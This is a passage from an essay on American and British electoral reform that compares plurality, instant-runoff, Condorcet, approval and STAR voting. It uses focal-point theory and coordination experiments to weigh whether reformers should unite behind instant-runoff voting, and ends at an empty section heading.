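# Complexity as a barrier to electoral reform: the case for adopting one imperfect voting system first

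## Plurality voting and the rules proposed to replace it

A voting rule consists of a ballot, which limits what voters can express, and a count, which turns the ballots into a winner. Most public elections in the United States use plurality voting, as do elections to the British and Canadian Houses of Commons. Each voter names one candidate, and the candidate with the most votes wins, even without a majority. The British call the rule first-past-the-post, and American reformers often call it choose-one voting.

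Reformers who want to replace plurality voting have argued for decades about which rule should come next, partly over complexity. Some argue that everyone should unite behind a simple, well-known alternative, usually instant-runoff voting (IRV), even if a more accurate rule exists, because divided and complicated proposals leave plurality in place. Judging that claim requires knowing what a voter does under each rule and how the same voters can elect different winners under different rules.

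Few specialists defend plurality. *And the loser is... Plurality Voting* (Laslier, 2011) reports a vote among 22 of them, held at a workshop in Normandy in the summer of 2010, on the best rule for electing the mayor of their town. Participants could approve as many of 18 rules as they liked. Approval voting received 15 approvals, IRV 10, the two most popular Condorcet methods 9 and 8, and plurality none. The ballot was improvised, the group was small and included campaigners for particular rules, and some participants had a committee in mind rather than a large electorate. The order of the top rules therefore deserves little weight, but plurality's lack of any approvals is harder to dismiss.

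### Vote-splitting and spoilers

Vote-splitting happens when similar candidates divide the voters who would back either of them, so that a candidate whom most voters like less wins. The standard American example is the 2000 presidential election, in which George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by about 500 votes. Ralph Nader, whom most people considered closer to Al Gore than to Bush, received far more votes than that. *A voting theory primer for rationalists* recounts that many concluded Gore would have won under almost any other rule.

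On this account Nader was a spoiler. *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House* (2022) uses one of the more common definitions of a spoiler, a losing candidate whose removal would change the winner. Besides producing occasional odd results, plurality voting leads voters who fear wasting their vote to abandon their favorite candidate for one who looks electable. Wolk, Quinn and Ogren (2023), in *STAR Voting, equality of voice, and voter satisfaction*, argue that this habit favors incumbents, familiar names and candidates with money.

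### One electorate under five rules

Suppose 100 voters choose among L on the left, C in the center and R on the right. The numbers are contrived so that the rules pick different winners. When one candidate is far ahead, all of these rules usually pick the same winner.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | L | C | R |
| 16 | C | R | L |
| 9 | C | L | R |
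| 35 | R | C | L |

Under plurality, L wins with 40 votes, against 35 for R and 25 for C. Yet 60 of the 100 voters prefer C to L, and 51 prefer R to L. C is a spoiler because R would have beaten L if C had not run.

Under IRV, voters rank the candidates, and the count begins with first choices. If nobody has a majority, the candidate with the fewest votes is eliminated, and each of those ballots moves to the voter's next choice still in the race. This repeats until someone has a majority of the remaining ballots. In the example, C is eliminated with 25 votes, 16 of those ballots go to R and 9 to L, and R wins by 51 to 49. Americans usually call the rule ranked choice voting (RCV), a name that also covers its multi-winner form. It is used far more widely than any of the other proposed rules. *Simpler Than You Think* (2026) reports that RCV reached about 14 million American voters and 52 jurisdictions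 as of October 2025.

IRV handles a spoiler like Nader well. *Split Cycle* (2020) includes imaginary ranked ballots for Florida on which no voter places Bush between Gore and Nader. That makes Gore and Nader "clones", and under IRV the presence of a clone cannot cause someone outside the pair to win. Nader is eliminated and his ballots pass to Gore. A losing candidate who is not a clone can still change an IRV result. L is such a candidate among the 100 voters, since without L, C beats R by 65 to 35.

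Voting theorists call what happened to C a center squeeze. No voter ranks C last, but the rivals on either side take so many first choices that C is eliminated before any second choices for C can count. *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (2026) identifies the 2021 mayoral race in Hunters Hill, Australia, as an example. The best-known American example is Alaska's special election for the US House in August 2022, although such results have been rare in American IRV elections so far. The Democrat Mary Peltola led the first round with about 40% of the vote, ahead of the Republicans Sarah Palin with 31% and Nick Begich with 28%. Begich was eliminated, and Peltola then beat Palin. The ballots show that Begich would have beaten Peltola head-to-head, which makes Palin a spoiler by the definition above.

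Rachel Hutchinson, who writes for FairVote, the largest American organization campaigning for RCV, disputes that description. In *Defining the spoiler effect*, she reserves the term for cases where a majority bloc splinters and a minority bloc wins as a result. Many Begich voters ranked Peltola second, so on this view there was no single Republican bloc for Palin to split. Hutchinson adds that who wins any election depends on who runs in it. The disagreement is partly about the meaning of a word, and the narrower definition does capture what most voters worry about. But Peltola won even though a majority of Alaska's voters, whatever their party, preferred Begich to her.

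Condorcet methods are named after the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Voters rank the candidates as under IRV, but the count compares candidates two at a time. A candidate who beats every other candidate head to head is the Condorcet winner and takes the seat. C beats L by 60 to 40 and R by 65 to 35, so C wins. Woodall (1994), in *Properties of Preferential Election Rules*, worked through an election with the same structure and attributed the difference from IRV to timing. Under IRV, a voter's second choice counts only after the first has been eliminated. Because L survives to the final round, IRV never counts the 40 L voters' preference for C over R, whereas a Condorcet method gives it full weight from the start.

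Sometimes no Condorcet winner exists. If a third of the voters rank X>Y>Z, a third rank Y>Z>X and a third rank Z>X>Y, then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by two to one. Condorcet methods differ in how they resolve such a cycle, and the rule for doing so accounts for much of their complexity. One of the simpler methods runs the IRV count but stops as soon as one candidate would beat every other remaining candidate head-to-head. *Why Ranked Choice Voting Isn't Great* (2019) recommends this hybrid as a small addition to IRV. *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (2026) concludes that nobody can fully anticipate how candidates, parties and voters would respond to a Condorcet method until some jurisdiction tries one.

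Under approval voting, voters mark every candidate they accept instead of ranking them, and the candidate with the most marks wins. The ballot looks the same as a plurality ballot. The rankings in the table above do not determine the winner, because each voter also has to decide how far down the list to approve. Suppose 20 of the L voters and 17 of the R voters also approve C, 8 of the C voters who prefer R to L approve R, and 4 of the C voters who prefer L to R approve L. Then C wins with 62 marks to L's 44 and R's 43. If everyone marks only their first choice, the count is the same as under plurality and L wins with 40. *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election* (2023) has the same problem in its recount of Alaska's ballots under other rules, because under approval voting a second-place ranking could be worth anything from nothing to a full vote.

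STAR (Score Then Automatic Runoff) dates from 2014. Voters score each candidate from 0 to 5 and may give equal scores. The two candidates with the highest totals go to an automatic runoff, in which each ballot counts as one vote for the finalist with the higher score. If every voter gives 5 to their favorite, 3 to their second choice and 0 to their last, the totals are C 350, L 227 and R 223, and C wins the runoff against L by 60 to 40.

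The runoff is meant to discourage voters from scoring only their favorite. If the 35 R voters also gave C a 0, C and L would still be the finalists, but those 35 ballots would show no preference between them. L, the R voters' last choice, would win by 40 to 25. In the Alaska recount, STAR's result also depended less on guesswork than approval voting's did. Even if every voter had given their second choice a single star, Peltola would have had the highest score and then lost the runoff to Begich. STAR has even less of a record in political elections than approval voting, so nobody knows much about how real voters would use the scale.

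### Later-no-harm and favorite betrayal

Arguments between supporters of IRV and supporters of approval voting tend to center on two criteria, both about whether it is safe to vote honestly.

A rule meets later-no-harm if supporting a second choice can never hurt your first. IRV meets it because, as Woodall explained, your second choice has no effect until your first has lost. Approval voting does not meet it. In the approval count above, 20 of the L voters also marked C. Had they marked only L, C would have had 42 votes against 44 for L and 43 for R, and L would have won. A campaign that expected this would tell its supporters to mark only one name, and if every campaign did the same, approval voting would work like plurality voting. Under IRV, candidates can urge supporters to rank others without hurting their own chances.

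The criterion also has critics. Woodall reports that the philosopher Michael Dummett thought it "quite unreasonable". Wolk and colleagues object that IRV meets it only by leaving relevant preferences uncounted. The center squeeze supports this objection, since counting the L voters' second choices would have saved C from elimination.

A rule is free of favorite betrayal if a voter never needs to rank or rate another candidate above their sincere favorite to get a better result, a criterion that Small (2010) formalizes in *Geometric construction of voting methods that protect voters' first choices*. Plurality fails it badly, which is why people talk about lesser-evil voting. Small points out that IRV fails it too, although its campaigners often claim otherwise. The 100 voters show why. If the 40 L voters vote honestly, R wins, the candidate they like least. If 8 of them put C first instead,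 the first round becomes R 35, C 33, L 32. L is eliminated, the remaining L ballots pass to C, and C beats R by 65 to 35. R would still win if only seven switched, so the eighth voter changes the outcome alone, and could not have done so with any ballot that put L first.

Approval voting meets the criterion because a voter who wants to help a compromise candidate can mark both the compromise and the favorite. Small calls this protection "weak" because the voter avoids ranking the favorite below the compromise only by treating the two as equals. Suppose all 100 voters start by marking one name, and L leads with 40. If 16 of the R voters add a mark for C, C wins with 41. Those R voters have avoided their worst outcome without abandoning R, but their ballots don't show that they prefer R to C.

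Wolk and colleagues tried to measure how much these failures matter to a voter deciding what to do. They simulated 10,000 elections with six candidates and 101 voters, let part of the electorate vote strategically, and recorded the average gain to the voter whose switch tipped the result, as a share of the distance between that voter's favorite and an average candidate. Betraying one's favorite gained the voter 14% under plurality and 3% under IRV. Under approval voting, the most rewarding strategy was to approve only the preferred front-runner and anyone the voter liked better, which gained 10%. Under STAR, the best strategy was to exaggerate scores while keeping the candidates in their true order, which gained about 2%.

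STAR's good results should be discounted somewhat, because the figures depend on assumptions about which strategies voters know and use, and because Wolk is executive director of the Equal Vote Coalition, which campaigns for STAR. The 3% figure for IRV is more persuasive because it comes from critics of IRV. IRV sometimes rewards favorite betrayal, but apparently not often enough for most voters to think about it.

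Wolk and colleagues report that nobody has proposed a rule that meets both criteria in elections with more than two candidates, setting aside rules that pick the winner partly by lot. They prefer small failures of both to a serious failure of either, which is the thinking behind STAR. Condorcet methods cannot meet both criteria either, because Woodall (1996), in *Monotonicity and Single-Seat Election Rules*, proved that no rule that always elects the Condorcet winner can also meet later-no-harm. No rule meets every criterion that reasonable people want, and every rule gives some voters, in some situations, a reason to vote insincerely. Hutchinson, an advocate of IRV, and *Why Ranked Choice Voting Isn't Great*, a critic's essay, agree on this. An example in which a rule misbehaves is therefore not enough to reject it, because opponents can construct one for any alternative.

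## The argument for uniting behind one reform

If every voting rule gives bad results in some cases, reformers can keep raising counterexamples to each other's proposals without settling anything. They could instead look for a rule that enough people could agree to back, whether or not it is the best one. This is a coordination problem, and the standard account of how people solve such problems comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

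### Focal points

Schelling asked a group of people, most of them from around New Haven, Connecticut, where they would go to meet someone in New York City if they had not arranged a place and could not contact each other. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and when asked for the hour, nearly everyone chose noon. Many other places would have worked just as well, but each person could expect the other to think of Grand Central and to be reasoning in the same way.

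Schelling called an option like this a focal point, and many people now call it a Schelling point. It need not be better than the alternatives, but it must stand out in a way that everyone involved can see. *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* (2025) recounts another of Schelling's informal tests, in which 42 people had to match a partner's choice of heads or tails, and 36 chose heads. A random pair of them would have matched about three-quarters of the time, compared with half the time if they had tossed coins.

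The players in both puzzles want the same thing, but Schelling thought focal points would also work where people want different things, as long as they would rather agree than not. Rojo Arjona, Sitzia and Zheng (2022), in *Overcoming coordination failure in games with focal points*, illustrate this with Schelling's story of a couple who lose each other in a department store. The wife may prefer to meet at the travel counter and the husband among the sports goods, but if the lost-and-found desk is the obvious place, both should go there. A rational player, Schelling wrote, can "accept the lesser share if the clue points that way". People who want everyone to unite behind IRV ask reformers who prefer another rule to do the same.

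### The four premises and who holds them

Applied to voting reform, the argument has four premises. Plurality voting is worse than any serious rival. Reform passes only where reformers unite. They can unite on the option that already stands out, which in the United States is IRV. The gain from leaving plurality is larger than the loss from choosing a second-best replacement. If all four hold, someone who prefers approval voting, STAR or a Condorcet method should still campaign for IRV.

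The fullest statement of this argument is Technically Exists' blog post *Ranked choice voting is worth supporting* (2018), whose author thinks RCV is probably not the best single-winner rule. The post does not mention focal points, so the link to Schelling is an interpretation of its reasoning.

Specialists' low opinion of plurality supports the first premise in general, but some critics of IRV doubt that plurality is worse than IRV in particular. Technically Exists concedes that IRV allows some spoilers and sometimes rewards favorite betrayal, but points out that plurality has more of both problems. Under IRV, unlike plurality, a candidate can occasionally lose by gaining first-choice votes. The blogger responds by citing computer simulations in which IRV's winners satisfied voters better overall than plurality's.

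Plurality can also be defended on the grounds that it gives power to the largest group that can agree on a single candidate and pushes small parties to join large ones. *Don't Let this 'Voting Theorist' Curb Your Electoral Reform Momentum* (2017), an essay by Kristin Eberhard for the Sightline Institute, a think tank in the Pacific Northwest, reports that the researcher who led a critical study of IRV in Burlington, Vermont, prefers plurality for the second reason.

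People on both sides of the argument over IRV say that division among reformers keeps plurality in place. The blogger Technically Exists worries about a "nightmare scenario" in which the movement splits into factions for and against RCV and each campaigns against the other's reform. Politicians who benefit from plurality could then always find one group of reformers to help them defeat the other. The blogger hopes this is far-fetched but expects trouble from milder versions.

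Eberhard describes a milder version, in which a "Voting Theorist" appears once a campaign gains momentum, argues for approval voting, STAR or score voting (STAR without the runoff), and cites Burlington's 2009 mayoral election, where IRV did not elect the Condorcet winner. The essay is itself an example of the problem, since Eberhard spends much of it arguing that the rival rules would have done no better in Burlington, and that approval voting would most likely have elected the Republican, who would have lost to either main opponent head-to-head.

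Supporters of other rules have made the same complaint about themselves. Electowiki's *Voting reform statement*, which members of a mailing list for voting theorists drafted, admits that by promoting so many systems the theorists had divided their support and helped keep plurality voting in place. The signatories promised to speak well of every system on their list in public and to unite behind approval voting, which they chose because it is the simplest case of all the others. They left IRV off the list.

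All of this is testimony from participants, none of whom compares campaigns in which reformers were united with those in which they were divided. In 2022, Seattle's voters adopted RCV for primaries even though approval voting was on the same ballot. Technically Exists also weakens the premise by conceding that most campaigns are local and the rest are at most statewide, so different rules can win in different places. If so, reformers only have to stop attacking one another, not back the same rule. Some effective altruists, who try to direct money to where it does the most good, have drawn this more modest conclusion. They would support whichever replacement has the best chance in a given city or state and spend nothing on discrediting the others.

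Eberhard chooses IRV as the common option because people have tested it. The essay compares IRV to a building that has withstood decades of weather, and its rivals to "architectural drawings" that look perfect because nobody has built them. Fargo, North Dakota, and St. Louis, Missouri, have used approval voting since Eberhard wrote the essay, but IRV has still been used far more.

The last premise, about gains and losses, depends on how much a reformer thinks IRV improves on plurality. If plurality is worth 0, IRV 2 and the reformer's favorite rule 3, a campaign for IRV is the better bet when it is more than one and a half times as likely to succeed as a campaign for the favorite. For someone who thinks IRV is worth only 1, it must be more than three times as likely to succeed. This calculation leaves out the objection that adopting IRV may make it harder to adopt the favorite later.

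### A game with two camps

Suppose one camp of reformers prefers IRV, another prefers approval voting, and each must choose which rule to campaign for. If both campaign for the same rule, it passes, and each camp gets a payoff of 3 if that rule is its favorite or 2 if it is the other camp's. If they campaign for different rules, plurality stays and both get 0. The table lists the IRV camp's payoff first.

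| | Approval camp backs IRV | Approval camp backs approval voting |
|---|---|---|
| **IRV camp backs IRV** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **IRV camp backs approval voting** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Two outcomes are stable, one in which everyone backs IRV and one in which everyone backs approval voting. In either case, a camp that switched on its own would see its payoff fall to 0, so both outcomes are Nash equilibria. Each camp prefers a different one, and the camps can't tell from the payoffs which to expect.

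In a third equilibrium, each camp chooses at random, with odds that leave the other camp indifferent between its two options. If the approval camp backs approval voting with probability *q*, the IRV camp earns 3(1 − *q*) on average by backing IRV and 2*q* by backing approval voting. These are equal when *q* is 3/5. By the same reasoning, the IRV camp backs IRV three times in five. The camps back the same reform with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%, so plurality survives 52% of the time. Each camp earns 1.2 on average.

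A camp that accepted the rival's system would get 2. So if something makes IRV the obvious choice, the approval camp does better by going along with it than by taking its chances. This is the simplest form of the argument for uniting, and given these payoffs it works whether or not IRV stands out for a good reason.

Now suppose that the approval camp thinks IRV is worse than plurality and values it at −1, while the other numbers stay the same. Uniting on IRV is no longer an equilibrium, however well known IRV is, because the approval camp can get 0 instead of −1 by returning to its own campaign and letting plurality survive. The only remaining equilibrium is for both camps to back approval voting, which still gives the IRV camp 2. The argument for uniting now implies that IRV supporters, rather than approval supporters, should give way.

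A camp gets its way if it can convince the other that it would rather keep plurality than accept the other's rule, so each camp has a reason to exaggerate its dislike of that rule. If both camps really do value the rival's rule at −1, each does best to back its own favorite whatever the other does, so plurality stays.

Some reformers do hold such views. According to Electowiki, some of the signatories thought IRV better than plurality and would support it, while others thought it as bad or worse and would oppose it. The blog post *A Mathematical Case for Approval Voting* calls RCV "a hazard and danger to electoral reform as a whole". Its author now supports only approval voting, and mentions simplicity, transparency and trust as reasons to be careful about replacing plurality with anything else. How common such views are matters a great deal, but the Normandy vote doesn't show this, because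 the 12 specialists who withheld approval from IRV also withheld it from plurality.

The payoff of 0 for a split is also an assumption. If the camps can win in different cities, as Technically Exists thinks they can, then splitting is worth something to both. A camp still does better by joining its rival if splitting is worth less than 2 to it, but above 2 it does better campaigning alone.

### Experiments on conflicting preferences

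Economists have often run games like this one in laboratories. The best-known results are in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008), and Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich's *Web Appendix to "The Power of Focal Points is Limited"* gives the instructions. In one version, participants imagined that they and a stranger each had to go to Chicago's Sears Tower or to the AT&T Building across the street, and would each get $100 if they went to the same one. In another, students played for real money with an anonymous member of their class. Each chose X or Y, and both got $5 if their choices matched and nothing if they didn't.

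When the payoffs were equal, 76% chose X, the more obvious letter, so a random pair would have a 64% chance of matching. The researchers then gave some students a version in which Player 1 earned slightly more if both chose Y and Player 2 earned slightly more if both chose X. Van Elten and Penczynski repeated the experiment with 142 students in Mannheim and Heidelberg, and *Coordination games with asymmetric payoffs* (2019) reports both sets of results. The table shows how often random pairs would match.

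| Payoffs for a match | 2008 experiment | German repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 64% | 93% |
| 5 and 5.10 | 38% | 49% |
| 5 and 6 | 46% | 49% |
| 5 and 10 | 47% | 50% |

Pairs who tossed coins would have matched 50% of the time. Once payoffs differed, even by ten cents, the obvious letter no longer helped players match. The two camps' payoffs of 2 and 3 lie between the last two rows, and the observed rates are close to the 48% that the camps achieve by choosing at random. Selfishness was only part of the explanation. In the original experiment, when the difference was only ten cents, many players chose the letter that paid the other person more, and pairs where both gave way failed to match.

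Van Elten and Penczynski also looked at how players reasoned. Each student wrote a message to persuade a teammate, and research assistants classified the messages. With equal payoffs, 48 of the 56 messages that showed some strategic thinking started from the idea that people would be drawn to X. With the ten-cent difference, which gave the students something to disagree about, only 9 of 92 did. Most of the others started by assuming that people would go for the higher payoff.

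Raising the stakes did not help people coordinate when their payoffs were unequal. In *Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games*, Parravano and Poulsen (2015) had 288 students choose between A and B for about 50p, £5 or £15. With equal payoffs, the matching rate was 75% at the lowest stake, 72% at the middle one and 96% at the highest. With unequal payoffs, it was about 50% at every stake. If reformers behave in the same way, stressing the importance of getting rid of plurality will not make them agree on a replacement.

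Making the focal point more conspicuous helped somewhat. Rojo Arjona and colleagues showed 210 students a pie with one red slice and either one, two, six or ten white ones. Choices of the red slice rose by about 20% between the smallest pie and the largest, both when the players' interests agreed and when each had a different favorite. Even so, fewer players chose red when their favorites differed. Another 98 students saw pies of every size, and they chose red more often than the first group in almost every game, at every size. The researchers attribute this to people learning to rely on the red slice where it was obvious and continuing to do so where it was less obvious.

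Focal points also remained more effective when the game looked like bargaining. *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* describes a 2013 experiment in which two players on opposite sides of a table claimed discs worth money, and both got nothing if they claimed the same disc. Players tended to claim the discs nearest to them, which avoided clashes. They still did so when the discs could not be divided equally, though less consistently. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), in *The Pizza Night Game*, found that unequal payoffs alone do not weaken focal points, but disagreement between the players about which outcome they want does. IRV supporters may therefore gain more than everyone else from a united campaign without weakening the focal point, but a dispute over which rule to unite behind is the kind of conflict that does weaken it.

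The experiments mostly involved one-off choices between strangers who could not talk to each other. Reform groups can talk, make deals and take turns, so the matching rates do not apply to them directly. The experiments are still evidence against the idea that IRV's fame alone should be enough to unite reformers who disagree about the goal.

Another experiment suggests that fame helps people coordinate when only one option is famous. In *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024) gave students sets of two American presidents and one Chinese city and paid them $5 for choosing the same option as a partner. When the presidents were the little-known James Buchanan and Franklin Pierce and the city was Shanghai, 74% chose Shanghai. When the presidents were Abraham Lincoln and George Washington and the city was the less famous Tianjin, 40% chose Washington,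 37% Lincoln and 22% Tianjin, and pairs matched about as often as they would by chance. The students had no favorites, so the experiment didn't test whether fame helps when people want different outcomes. But it does suggest that IRV can be a focal point only while it is much better known than its rivals.

### How instant-runoff voting came to stand out

For now, instant-runoff voting (IRV) is much better known than approval voting, STAR or Condorcet methods. Australia has used IRV to elect its House of Representatives for more than a century, and Ireland uses it to elect its president. The other methods have no comparable record in national elections.

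In the United States, IRV owes much of its fame to FairVote, which began in Cincinnati in 1992 as Citizens for Proportional Representation. It formed when several small groups merged to promote systems in which a party with a fifth of the votes wins about a fifth of the seats. Rob Richie, who led the organization for its first three decades, originally favored the German system, in which extra seats bring each party's total into line with its share of the vote. After Richie published an article saying so in 1991, the veteran British campaigner Enid Lakeman, then 87, wrote to object. Lakeman thought the only system worth supporting was the single transferable vote, the multi-winner form of RCV.

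Richie eventually agreed, for reasons specific to American government. Voters elect presidents, governors and mayors one at a time, and no proportional system can divide a single office. Most local elections are nonpartisan, which rules out systems that rely on party lists. A ranked ballot can be used in all of these elections, with IRV for single offices and the single transferable vote for councils and legislatures. FairVote's choice of IRV therefore owed more to its plans for proportional representation than to how IRV compares with approval voting or a Condorcet method for electing a mayor. In Schelling's theory, a focal point need not be chosen on its merits, but a reformer who doubts that IRV is the best single-winner rule might reasonably care how it became the focal point.

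San Francisco's voters rejected a proportional system in 1996 and adopted IRV in 2002, and other cities followed. IRV also attracted funding. Ogren (2022), an essay for a philanthropic funding contest, put annual budgets at about $3 million for FairVote, about $1.5 million for the Center for Election Science, which promotes approval voting, and less than $50,000 for the Equal Vote Coalition, which promotes STAR. Individual campaigns for RCV spent more than any of these groups. In 2020, a successful one in Alaska cost $6.8 million and an unsuccessful one in Massachusetts cost $10 million.

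Ogren, a co-author of Wolk's paper on STAR, is not a strong supporter of IRV but agrees that it has by far the best name recognition. The essay lists several things that might persuade voters to adopt a rule, including its simplicity and how good it seems at first, but Ogren is most confident about a track record elsewhere. Janssen (1997), in *Focal Points*, divides theories of focal points into those about how people reason from the descriptions of their options and those about how they adapt their behavior over time. IRV's position in the United States fits the second kind better, because each adoption makes the next one seem less strange.

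One problem with uniting behind one reform is that if reformers always back the rule with the longest record, no other rule can build one. Ogren advises donors not to fund IRV, which already attracts the most money, and instead to pay for campaigns for STAR or a Condorcet method in a few cities. These campaigns would remove the stigma of being untested and show whether voters want such rules. Ogren bases the advice on rough estimates of cost and benefit, but the argument that the campaigns would provide useful information does not depend on the exact figures.

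Ogren also suggests a way to use IRV's fame to promote another rule. Voters may like "ranked choice voting" without knowing how the votes are counted. Condorcet methods also use ranked ballots, so campaigners could present one under a name like "Equal Ranked Choice Voting". If the focal point is the ranked ballot and its name, reformers could unite behind those while still debating how to count the votes. The argument for uniting behind a familiar option would then support a Condorcet method almost as well as it supports IRV, unless the more complex count puts voters off.

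### Canada, 2015 to 2017

Canada came close to changing its voting system without agreeing on a replacement. In June 2015 Justin Trudeau, whose Liberal Party was then the third largest in the House of Commons, promised that October's federal election would be the last under first-past-the-post. He did not name a new system, but said a committee of all parties would study the options, including ranked ballots and proportional representation. The Liberals won a majority of the seats with just under 40% of the vote.

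Trudeau preferred ranked ballots, meaning IRV in single-member districts. The New Democrats and the Greens wanted proportional representation, and the Conservatives insisted on a referendum before any change. In December 2016 the committee recommended a referendum on a proportional system but left the government to design it. Its Liberal members dissented and argued that the timetable was too short. In February 2017 Trudeau abandoned the promise, saying that no clear preference for a new system had emerged, let alone a consensus.

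The parties' payoffs differed from those of the two camps, who each get 2 from the rival's system, although the result looks like the outcome in which the camps split and plurality wins. The Liberals sit between the other large parties and are many voters' second choice, so IRV would probably have given them even more seats, and the New Democrats had reason to see it as worse than the existing system. Trudeau argued that proportional representation would give too much power to small extreme parties. A focal point cannot help when each side thinks the other's reform is worse than no reform.

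Disagreement may not have been decisive. The Liberals had enough seats to pass a law without another party's support, and a party that has just won a majority under the old rules has less reason to change them. Trudeau later expressed regret about the outcome, and when he announced his resignation in January 2025, he said he wished Canadians could mark a second and third choice on their ballots. A united movement for IRV would have made the promise harder to abandon, but it would have had to include New Democrats who expected IRV to cost them seats.

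## Why complicated proposals lose referendums

To win a referendum, electoral reformers need votes from people who rarely think about voting rules. Advocates of starting with a simple reform expect these voters to reject anything they find hard to understand.

Voters often back electoral reform in referendums. Qvortrup, in *Le référendum britannique sur le système de vote alternatif* (2011), lists 19 referendums on electoral systems since 1980, nine of which led to change. In another five, most voters backed the reform, but turnout was too low or the Yes vote fell short of a higher threshold. Those five majorities somewhat overstate support for reform. In Italy, a referendum fails unless half the electorate takes part, so opponents can defeat a proposal by staying at home, which leaves mostly supporters to vote.

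Qvortrup compiled the list to put the United Kingdom's referendum of May 2011 in context. In that vote, 67.9% of voters opposed replacing plurality with IRV, which the British call the alternative vote (AV). Political scientists surveyed voters throughout the campaign, so much of the evidence on why people vote No comes from it.

### Unsure voters keep what they know

A No vote keeps a system people already know, so those who are unsure what a reform would do may vote No to be safe. Economists call this status quo bias. The best evidence that complexity strengthens it comes from Switzerland. Hessami and Resnjanskij (2018), in *Complex Ballot Propositions, Individual Voting Behavior, and Status quo Bias*, used surveys taken after each vote to study 223 federal referendums between 1981 and 2010. They measured a proposal's complexity by the number of words about it in the booklet the government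 sends to every household. They estimate that moving a proposal from the 10th to the 90th percentile of complexity would cut its support by 5.6 percentage points, enough to defeat another 12% of the proposals in the sample.

The effect was about the same among people who had not used the booklet, so a long text was probably a sign of a complicated proposal and not just tedious to read. Complexity also reduced turnout. Voters who found it hard to form an opinion were 11.5 points less likely to take part and 4.7 points more likely to vote No. The people who stayed at home were disproportionately those inclined to keep things as they were, which partly offset the harm to the reforms. Without this offset, complexity would have hurt the reforms almost 50% more.

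American voters can also skip a ballot question while voting on everything else. Reilly and Richey (2011), in *Ballot Question Readability and Roll-Off*, scored the readability of 1,211 state ballot questions from 1997 to 2007 and found that more people left a question blank when it was harder to read.

It is less clear that confused Americans vote No. Binder (2010), in *Getting it Right or Playing it Safe?*, used mostly exit polls to find out which voters were confused by 14 ballot measures in California and Washington. Some measures, including one on renewable energy, confused more than half of voters. But confused voters were more likely than others to vote No on at most 5 of the 14, and they were less likely to vote No on California's ban on same-sex marriage. In the 1990s, the political scientists Shaun Bowler and Todd Donovan found that measures with longer titles attract more No votes,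 but Binder found no such relationship among the 14 measures. Measures with longer full texts did get more No votes, but the relationship shrank by nearly half when Binder left out one very long measure.

The Swiss study deserves more weight because it covers many more votes and accounts for people who abstain, whereas Binder mostly interviewed people who had just voted. But even the Swiss estimate of 5.6 points is small compared with the margins in many referendums on voting systems. Complexity could decide a close vote, but an effect of that size would not have changed the result of the United Kingdom's referendum on IRV.

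### Arguments that voters cannot check

*Moloch's Toolbox (2/2)*, a chapter of Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), gives a different reason why it is hard to win support for reform. In the chapter's dialogue, a visitor from another planet asks why people who dislike first-past-the-post don't vote to replace it. An economist named Cecie answers that voters could probably follow an explanation if somebody worked on the diagrams and videos, but they wouldn't know whether to trust it.

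Cecie compares voters to venture capitalists, who often meet entrepreneurs who are smarter than they are but have bad companies. An investor who believes every clever argument soon loses a lot of money, so investors learn to discount clever arguments. Voters have learned the same lesson from politicians. Many people want to change the system for their own reasons, and voters who can't tell a good proposal from a bad one could find their diagrams just as convincing.

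If this is right, a better explanation of a complicated rule won't help much. Someone who hears how a Condorcet method resolves cycles, or why STAR needs a runoff, learns mainly that the speaker knows more than they do. They will also hear equally fluent people give examples of the rule producing a bad result, since every rule has such examples. A simple count has an advantage because voters can check it themselves, and so does a rule with a long record, because voters can ask what happened in the places that used it.

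Yudkowsky gives no data, but Dyck and Pearson-Merkowitz (2018), in *Ballot Initiatives and Status Quo Bias*, report two survey experiments whose results partly fit his explanation. Arguments against a ballot measure produced more No votes, while arguments in favor did not produce more Yes votes. Distrust of clever arguments would explain why the supporters' case failed, but not why the opponents' case worked. Dyck and Pearson-Merkowitz think people give more weight to negative information. They also dispute that uninformed voters favor No by default. On their account, opponents still have to persuade voters, though less than supporters do.

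### Party cues

Voters who can't judge a proposal can still look at who supports and opposes it. Political scientists call these signals cues. Binder's exit polls suggest that cues reduce confusion. On a California measure requiring doctors to notify parents before a minor's abortion, voters who knew Planned Parenthood's position were about ten points less likely to be confused than those who didn't know it or had it wrong. The same was true of voters who knew the parties' positions on same-sex marriage. A complicated proposal with a well-known backer may therefore be easier to vote on than a simple one without one.

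Bowler and Donovan (2013) argue in *The Limits of Electoral Reform* that parties have good reason to take sides on voting rules, because any change helps some of them and hurts others. In the UK's 2011 referendum on IRV, the Liberal Democrats, a smaller party that expected to gain seats, supported the change, and the Conservatives opposed it. Allowing for age, income, education and other factors, Bowler and Donovan estimate that identifying with the Liberal Democrats made a person 35 points more likely to support IRV, and identifying with the Conservatives made them 24 points less likely. Identifying with Labour made no difference. Labour's leader, Ed Miliband, backed IRV, but Qvortrup reports that more than 150 of the party's MPs opposed it and only 50 declared their support.

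The same survey interviewed people several times. Between March and May, Conservatives became even more opposed and Liberal Democrats even more supportive, while Labour voters stayed about evenly split. By May, each group's views matched those of its party's leaders.

Party explained only part of people's choices. A model that included it predicted 65% of those choices correctly, only four points better than one that left it out. Adding people's beliefs about the two systems raised this to 78%. For example, people who strongly agreed that IRV makes some votes count more than others were 33 points less likely to support it than those who strongly disagreed. But Conservatives were also more likely to hold that belief, and some of them may have adopted it to justify a choice they had already made out of party loyalty.

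A cue can also put people off. The main leaflet against IRV showed an unflattering photograph of Nick Clegg, the Liberal Democrat leader, who had recently broken a promise on student fees. A later poster read "No to President Clegg". These gave Labour voters who might have liked ranked ballots a reason to vote No that was unrelated to how votes are counted.

### Campaigns about cost and confusion

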